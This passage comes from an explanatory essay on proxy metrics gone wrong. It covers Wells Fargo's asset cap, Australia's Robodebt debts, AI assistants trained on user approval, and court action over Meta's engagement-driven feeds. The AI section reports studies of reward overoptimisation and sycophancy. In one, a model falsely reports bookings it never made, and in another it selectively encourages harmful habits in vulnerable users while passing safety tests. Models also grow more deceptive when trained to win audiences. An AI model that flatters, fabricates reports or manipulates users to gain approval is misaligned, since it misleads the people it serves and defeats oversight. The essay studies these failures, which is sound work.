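1. Within 60 days, submit plans for better oversight by the board and better control of risk, and get the Federal Reserve's approval.
2. Put the plans into practice. They had to give risk staff independence from the businesses they checked and a direct line to the board, and make pay consistent with controlling risk.
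3. Pass a review by outside experts whom the Federal Reserve accepted.

These requirements addressed the faults that had kept the warnings from the board. The order required the outside review by September 2018 but allowed extensions, and the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025.

The cost of the cap is uncertain because nobody can observe how much the bank would have grown without it. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* describes several business lines as "hamstrung", and the bank had about $2.1 trillion in assets by March 2026, according to Wells Fargo (2026). As a rough estimate, if the bank would otherwise have grown by 3% a year and earned a 1% profit on the extra assets, the cap cost it about $0.6 billion in the first year and $4.5 billion in the seventh. The total would be some $17 billion, nearly six times the 2020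 settlement.

The timing of a penalty matters as much as its total. A bank pays a fine once, and after that only the risk of another fine gives its managers a reason to repair anything. If the misconduct earned more than the fine, they can treat the fine as a business expense. An asset cap costs the bank more each year until the repairs are done, so the regulator does not have to estimate how large a penalty would be enough. The cap also gave Wells Fargo's managers, who had put sales growth ahead of risk control, a reason to see better controls as the way to grow.

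But a cap also hurts shareholders who had no part in the misconduct, and may deprive customers of loans. Its success depends on whether the regulator can tell real repairs from paperwork, since a bank could aim to satisfy the reviewers just as its staff had aimed to satisfy the scorecard. To guard against this, the Federal Reserve required another outside review to test whether the changes worked and would last once they were part of the bank's normal business. It kept the rest of the order in force until that review was complete, and ended the order on 5 March 2026.

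It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the cap. InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) calls the penalty "unprecedented", so there is no earlier case for comparison. The bank also changed its leaders and faced more than a dozen other regulatory orders. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the bank's management and board as well as strict supervision.

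## Australia's automated welfare debts

In July 2015 the Australian government began using software to do most of the work of deciding who owed it money for overpaid benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and issued debts to people who couldn't explain a difference. By November 2019 the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, according to Justice Murphy's 2021 Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

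The goal was a welfare system that paid people what the law entitled them to and recovered money paid by mistake. Two proxies replaced this goal. The software estimated what a person earned each fortnight by dividing their annual income evenly, and ministers and senior officials treated projected budget savings as a sign that the system was working well.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases many benefits on the income a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Employers only had to tell the tax office what they paid someone over a financial year. Robodebt spread that sum evenly across the period the employer reported, which was often the whole year.

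Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The worker claims benefits only in the idle fortnights and truthfully declares no income. The employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. To put a size on the error, suppose also that the benefit is $550 a fortnight and that recipients lose 60 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $150. (These rates are invented.)

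| | Each working fortnight | Each idle fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim made | $40 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $510 |

Thirteen overpayments of $510 make a debt of $6,630. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $7,293. That is more than the $7,150 in benefits the worker received all year, all of which the worker was entitled to.

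Averaging is harmless for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. It gives the wrong result here because a benefit can't fall below zero. In a fortnight with work, the worker's pay already reduces the benefit to zero, and earning more can't reduce it further. Averaging counts half of that pay in the fortnights without work, where it cancels nearly all the benefit.

The method was therefore least accurate for people with irregular work, whom fortnightly assessment is meant to protect. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains that it was also inaccurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging makes someone who studies on benefits from July to December and then starts a full-time job appear to have been working all year.

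Officials had rarely used averaging before. When they did, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting the result would be reliable.

### Savings as the measure of success

The government elected in 2013 had made budget control a main priority. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, had already begun to design the scheme. In May the government included it in a budget package that it expected would save $1.7 billion over five years.

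The plan called for 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, for gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. Until then, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later concluded that those files had probably already yielded most of the money. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), suggests that the planners had assumed hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant as many debts. This resembles the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because a pattern found in the most suspicious files may not apply to the rest.

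Once the scheme was running, its managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, according to the inquiry findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. False debts counted towards savings just as real ones did, and they were cheaper to raise because nobody investigated them. Correcting the averaging would have made the results look worse. Throughout 2016, managers reported record numbers of reviews to the minister and left out their staff's concerns.

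### Moving the burden of proof

Under the old process, a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers when they had paid the person. Robodebt dropped these checks in most cases, and the annual figure was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, wrote that the project had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" from the department to the individual, as quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017).

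Many people could not do that work. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. The department sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. It deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so people would have to respond online. Even those who replied could get a false debt, because if they confirmed that the annual total was right, the software averaged it, and nobody had warned them that it would.

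In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected roughly 60% of its reviews to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. It went ahead without properly evaluating the pilot. In September 2016 it expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts that relied on averaging.

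### The warnings that failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave the first warning that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, officials told Morrison that the plan would need new legislation. But within weeks they had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

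The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared. It also rejected his evidence that officials had described averaging as an established practice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

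By Christmas 2016 newspapers were running many stories about people with obviously wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, to explain the fault in averaging. In January a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. Tudge dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing about this, but it didn't address the incorrect debts. The Royal Commission found that he had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

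The Ombudsman opened an investigation that month. Social Services officials gave his office a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When his staff pressed for earlier advice, the officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to address the concerns it raised. The anti-corruption investigation found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

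In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability, transparency and planning. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported that the investigation also found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", but this was true only if people supplied their fortnightly earnings, and most had not. Ministers cited the findings for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations, most of which concerned how easy and fair the system was to use. Human Services had persuaded the office to leave out the question of legality.

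Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services complied with each ruling in the individual case but kept averaging other people's incomes. It didn't appeal, which could have settled the question at a higher level. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so few outsiders could see the pattern. In August 2018 a private law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the draft finalised or acted on it.

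### What stopped the scheme

Two recipients' cases in the Federal Court, *Masterton* and *Amato*, ended the scheme in 2019. That March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defending the method before a judge. It also followed its lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal counsel.

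The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. On 19 November the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. It then settled *Amato* and accepted a court declaration that the debt was invalid.

Each loss in the tribunal had affected only one debt, but a public judgment in the Federal Court would have threatened every averaged debt. The department could no longer contain the problem by correcting individual cases. Even then, eight months passed between the lawyers' first advice in *Masterton* and the announcement.

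### Was the aim legitimate?

Governments have good reason to recover money they have overpaid, and some Robodebt recipients did owe money. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a second judgment on the recipients' class action, describes one group whose debts, when recalculated properly, were at least as large as the sums the government had recovered, and another whose debts came from income details they had supplied themselves. The tax office's data was a reasonable way to find cases worth checking.

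But the old process had used the same data for that purpose and recovered overpayments without treating a discrepancy as proof, so the defence justifies data-matching but not averaging. The Royal Commission also called welfare fraud "miniscule" and noted that nobody knows how many of the recovered debts, if properly calculated, would have covered the cost of collecting them.

How much officials knew is a separate dispute. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents. Beach considered the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing much stronger for conduct after the start of 2017, but the settlement meant no court tested it at trial. The anti-corruption investigators found too little admissible evidence to refer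 Withnell or Wilson for prosecution.

The software did simple arithmetic by fixed rules and used no machine learning, so the failure can't be blamed on an opaque algorithm. The Royal Commission described it as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined steps, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Recipients struggled to check a debt because the notices didn't explain the calculation, but any official with a set of payslips could have found the error. Staff did see the errors and managers overruled them, so the problem was not the loss of checking skills that automation can cause.

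### Compensation and reform

In May 2020 the government announced it would cancel the debts. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A 2021 settlement added $112 million. After the Royal Commission published its findings, the claimants reopened the case, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million.

About 125,000 registered claimants will share up to $475 million from the Robodebt settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed $1,750 without further evidence. Others can claim $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The administrators expect to finish those payments by July 2028.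 In September 2026 Parliament exempted the compensation from tax and benefit income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, though that figure appears to include the cancelled debts, which the government was never lawfully owed. The scheme was meant to save money, but the two settlements alone cost about $660 million.

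The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would make it harder to repeat the deceptions of 2015 and 2017. Officials who propose a new policy would have to state whether it needs legislation and attach any legal advice on that question. Department heads would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The anti-corruption investigators reported in March 2026 that the government had carried out the reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman.

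Progress on the full list is harder to establish. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* reports that the government had implemented 28 recommendations within a year of responding to them. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, had completed 25 of the 26 it was leading by late 2024, and the remaining one concerned its data-matching with the tax office (Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*). Two years after the inquiry ended, the Australian Council of Social Service complained in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that the government had still not carried out every recommendation.

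The government has been slow to act on the Royal Commission's recommendations about automation itself. The Commission wanted it to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear route to appeal, and a body to audit the systems. The government has since begun work on regulation, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess the risks of automated decisions and explain them to the people affected (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

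In another automated welfare system, the employment department began suspending some of its harshest penalties for jobseekers more than two years ago because of software errors and failures to apply welfare policy correctly. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported in October that the penalties would resume the following week. The department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

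## AI assistants trained on users' approval

The companies that build AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT want answers that are accurate, useful and good for the person asking. No program can check all of this for every answer, so companies train the assistants partly on people's approval. This proxy is much harder to inspect than Robodebt's averaging. People may also approve of answers that flatter or mislead them.

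### How approval becomes a training signal

An assistant starts as a language model, which learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that, they usually train it on approval. They ask people which of two answers to the same question they prefer, or collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Asking a person about every answer during training would be far too slow. Developers instead use the recorded choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts human approval. In the standard version, the gap between two scores gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

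chance = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance of someone choosing A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Both methods make the score a target and favour answers unlike the ones people originally judged, where the score is least reliable (the extremal mechanism).

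### Optimising the score too hard

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how training on approval goes wrong. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stood in for people and picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these choices and optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. They then used the large model to check whether the answers had really improved.

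The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the "true" score from the large model rose and then fell. The turning point depends on how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over the answers the optimised model gives, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R is

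R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting model's average score is set to zero. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. In the first formula, the true score peaks when d = α/(2β).

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the formula gives these results:

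| Answers written per question (n) | Distance from start (d) | True score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Some developers penalise the assistant for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

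As with the school test scores, random errors that follow a bell curve can't explain why the true score fell. Either the errors had a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism caused the fall. The experiment's main weakness is that it used a reward model in place of people, who get tired and change their minds.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that this method produces a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

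Gains from collecting more feedback grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The rule closely fitted their experiments, although these also used a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, in place of people.

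### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) offer a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each way a system could behave as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction, and behaviour that lies further in that direction earns more of the reward.

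Suppose an assistant's answers have only two qualities, friendliness and accuracy. Neither can fall below 0, and their sum can't exceed 10. The true value of an answer is its friendliness plus twice its accuracy, but the reward model scores it as accuracy plus twice its friendliness.

Training starts with 2 units each of friendliness and accuracy. To raise the score fastest, it adds two units of friendliness for every unit of accuracy until it reaches the limit at 6 units of friendliness and 4 of accuracy. This raises the true value from 6 to 14. The score can then rise only if friendliness replaces accuracy, so training continues along the limit to 10 units of friendliness and none of accuracy. The score rises from 16 to 20, while the true value falls from 14 to 10. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm came from features that the proxy left out, but here the proxy fails even though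 it includes everything that matters.

Training on a proxy can start to lower the true reward when it hits a boundary and has to change direction. Suppose the developer knows that the proxy's direction is within θ degrees of the true one, and that training is heading φ degrees away from the proxy's direction. As long as θ and φ add up to less than 90°, the true reward must still be rising, so Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping as soon as the sum exceeds 90°.

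In the example, θ is about 37° and the edge lies about 72° from the proxy's direction, so the rule would stop training at the edge, where the true value is 14. A developer who believed θ was at most 15° would have continued training and made the assistant worse.

The researchers tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but using it meant losing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it stops training when there is any possibility of harm.

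Applying this to a chatbot would be hard because the developer would need a reliable estimate of θ. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a cruder approach, which stops training when scores on separate tests indicate over-optimisation. In a simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimised. The approach depends on tests that measure what the reward model misses, which OpenAI didn't have in April 2025.

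### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data.

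Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable metrics and released the model despite the testers' unease.

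OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model complimented users, but it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned trials with volunteers before some launches. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

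Facebook needed three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, but OpenAI fixed this in days because it still had the old model and could restore it without anyone else's agreement. The new signal was also too recent for much to depend on it, whereas Facebook's staff had to protect an established metric. Finally, the fault was obvious in ordinary conversations, so it threatened the product's reputation as well as its users.

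A subtler fault might have lasted much longer, since the user tests had given OpenAI no reason to look for one. A change may also be harder to undo once people are attached to a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum. Readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

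The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the supportive model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. They were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Across the three experiments, people rated supportive answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

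In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. When they were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. This suggests that labelling AI advice wouldn't solve the problem.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. They also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they did later. Even so, people gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to repair a relationship, which is a problem if such ratings are used for training.

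The preference data that developers train on suggests a milder problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three large collections of such data. In one, collected from paid workers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, collected from people in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

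But on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the gap rose to 23.4 points when someone had made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, which is close to the situation that Cheng and colleagues tested. In the five-country collection, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so people there slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The result evidently depends on whom developers ask and how they ask.

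Yang and colleagues doubt that approval is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. That training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the behaviour came from the original training text and the example answers, which developers choose.

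This is good evidence that users' preferences don't cause all sycophancy. It doesn't rule out that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the study examined three other models and didn't test the effect of adding live users' ratings.

### Learning which users to mislead

An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and others needed a booking or advice on a decision. In each round of training, the model talked to more users and learned from their ratings.

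In the booking task, the tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model was reporting bookings it had never made or steering users away from the trip.

In conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the model for encouraging a habit such as drug use. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged the habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

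A hypothetical example shows how this can raise approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable. Sensible advice wins approval from 70% of the other 980 and 10% of the 20, or 688 people. Encouraging the habit wins approval from 18 of the 20 and none of the others. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else sensible advice therefore wins approval from 704 people. The developer would see approval rise from 68.8% to 70.4% and might take it as a small improvement.

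Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. Mixing conventional safety training data into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

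All the users were simulated, and the researchers described the gameable ones in ways that suggested they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also appeared without such explicit clues. Nobody knows how often real users would reward harmful advice, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to target such users even when there are few of them.

### Training for an audience

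Companies can also train a model on whether its messages win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The models were supposed to base each message on a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. A language model simulated 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the simulated audience's comments. Another model then checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

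These are the results of the second version. An untrained copy of the same model would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained copy | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
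| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou also showed human participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches to see whether real people would respond as the simulated audience had. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%.

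The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Most of the posts were still accurate. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false, so winning an audience doesn't always require false claims. Still, training for sales and votes didn't reward accuracy, and in most cases accuracy declined.

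### Advertising, companions and personal agents

A subscriber who chats with an assistant for an extra hour usually pays nothing more, and the company pays for the computing. Advertising changes this, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

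OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) put the company's advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year and its weekly users at more than a billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after a surge on Cyber Monday. Even the higher rate is only about $3 a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of room to seek more.

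*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages and helps to choose the ads. Ad selection runs separately from the system that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), so a delay in finding an ad doesn't hold up a reply. The separation should also make it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer directly, but it doesn't determine what OpenAI rewards the assistant for during training or which version it releases.

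OpenAI's 2025 account lists the kinds of reward signal the company uses but not their weights. According to the account, OpenAI also looks at usage patterns before a release, as well as ratings from a small group of users. The time people spend on ChatGPT could therefore shape it even if no reward signal includes that time. If OpenAI repeatedly released whichever version people used most, it would select for engagement much as a ranking system does. The account doesn't show how much weight usage has in these decisions, and it predates ChatGPT's ads.

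The same problem is more serious for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. A long conversation may mean that the chatbot has comforted a lonely person, or that it has taken the place of a friend. Time spent does not distinguish between the two, and a thumbs-up may not either. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a person about serious matters.

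Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse go further, because they act through users' own accounts. Users' approval would be a risky signal for training them, whatever signals the two companies actually use, because a user often sees only the agent's report of what it did, as in the booking experiment. An agent also has access to a lot of personal information about its user, which can make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

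Developers have a better measure than user approval for some of an agent's work. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, for example, developers can check the airline's records to see whether a ticket exists, regardless of what the agent reported or how the user rated it. It is much harder to check whether it was the right ticket for that user.

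## Courts and regulators try to change addictive feeds

YouTube and Facebook mostly changed their ranking systems when their managers saw a reason to. In 2026, juries, judges and state governments in the United States began to force changes on them, on the grounds that features designed to raise engagement were harming teenagers. The most detailed ruling came on 6 August, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico held that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance. He ordered their owner, Meta, to pay $567 million and to cap the time teenagers spend on the two apps. He also found that Meta's recommendation algorithms helped cause the harm, but did not order Meta to change their design.

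### What the New Mexico court found

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury decided that the company had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and gave his reasons in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

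A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to fish in a navigable river. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court could order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the damage, but could not close the factory or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

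Much of the evidence came from Meta's own research. A May 2020 presentation described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and interactions as Instagram's "currency". One of its graphics showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. The presentation also explained that teenagers are vulnerable because the part of the brain responsible for judgement and planning is still immature. In August 2022, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. A June 2023 presentation said that "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

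Engagement was most clearly a poor proxy when the software recommended people to each other. An adult with a sexual interest in children engages with children's accounts, so a system that predicts engagement will recommend more of those accounts to that adult. In June 2019, an internal study found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them.

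Arvind Narayanan, testifying as an expert on social media algorithms, explained that these systems optimise for whatever goals their developers set. He told the jury that Meta could give more weight to safety or education, or ask users more often what they value. He had also found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments, and suggested that it measure value over the long run. A short test can mislead a company even about the metric it is trying to improve, as YouTube found when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

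Biedscheid acknowledged that social media helps people keep in touch with friends and family, gives members of marginalised groups a community they may lack offline, and brings customers to small businesses. He also accepted that Meta shares the blame with other companies. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Criminals who blackmail children with sexual images mainly use Snapchat. But a company can be liable for a nuisance without being its only cause, and school staff had testified that Instagram gave them more trouble than other apps.

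### Does social media cause teenagers' distress?

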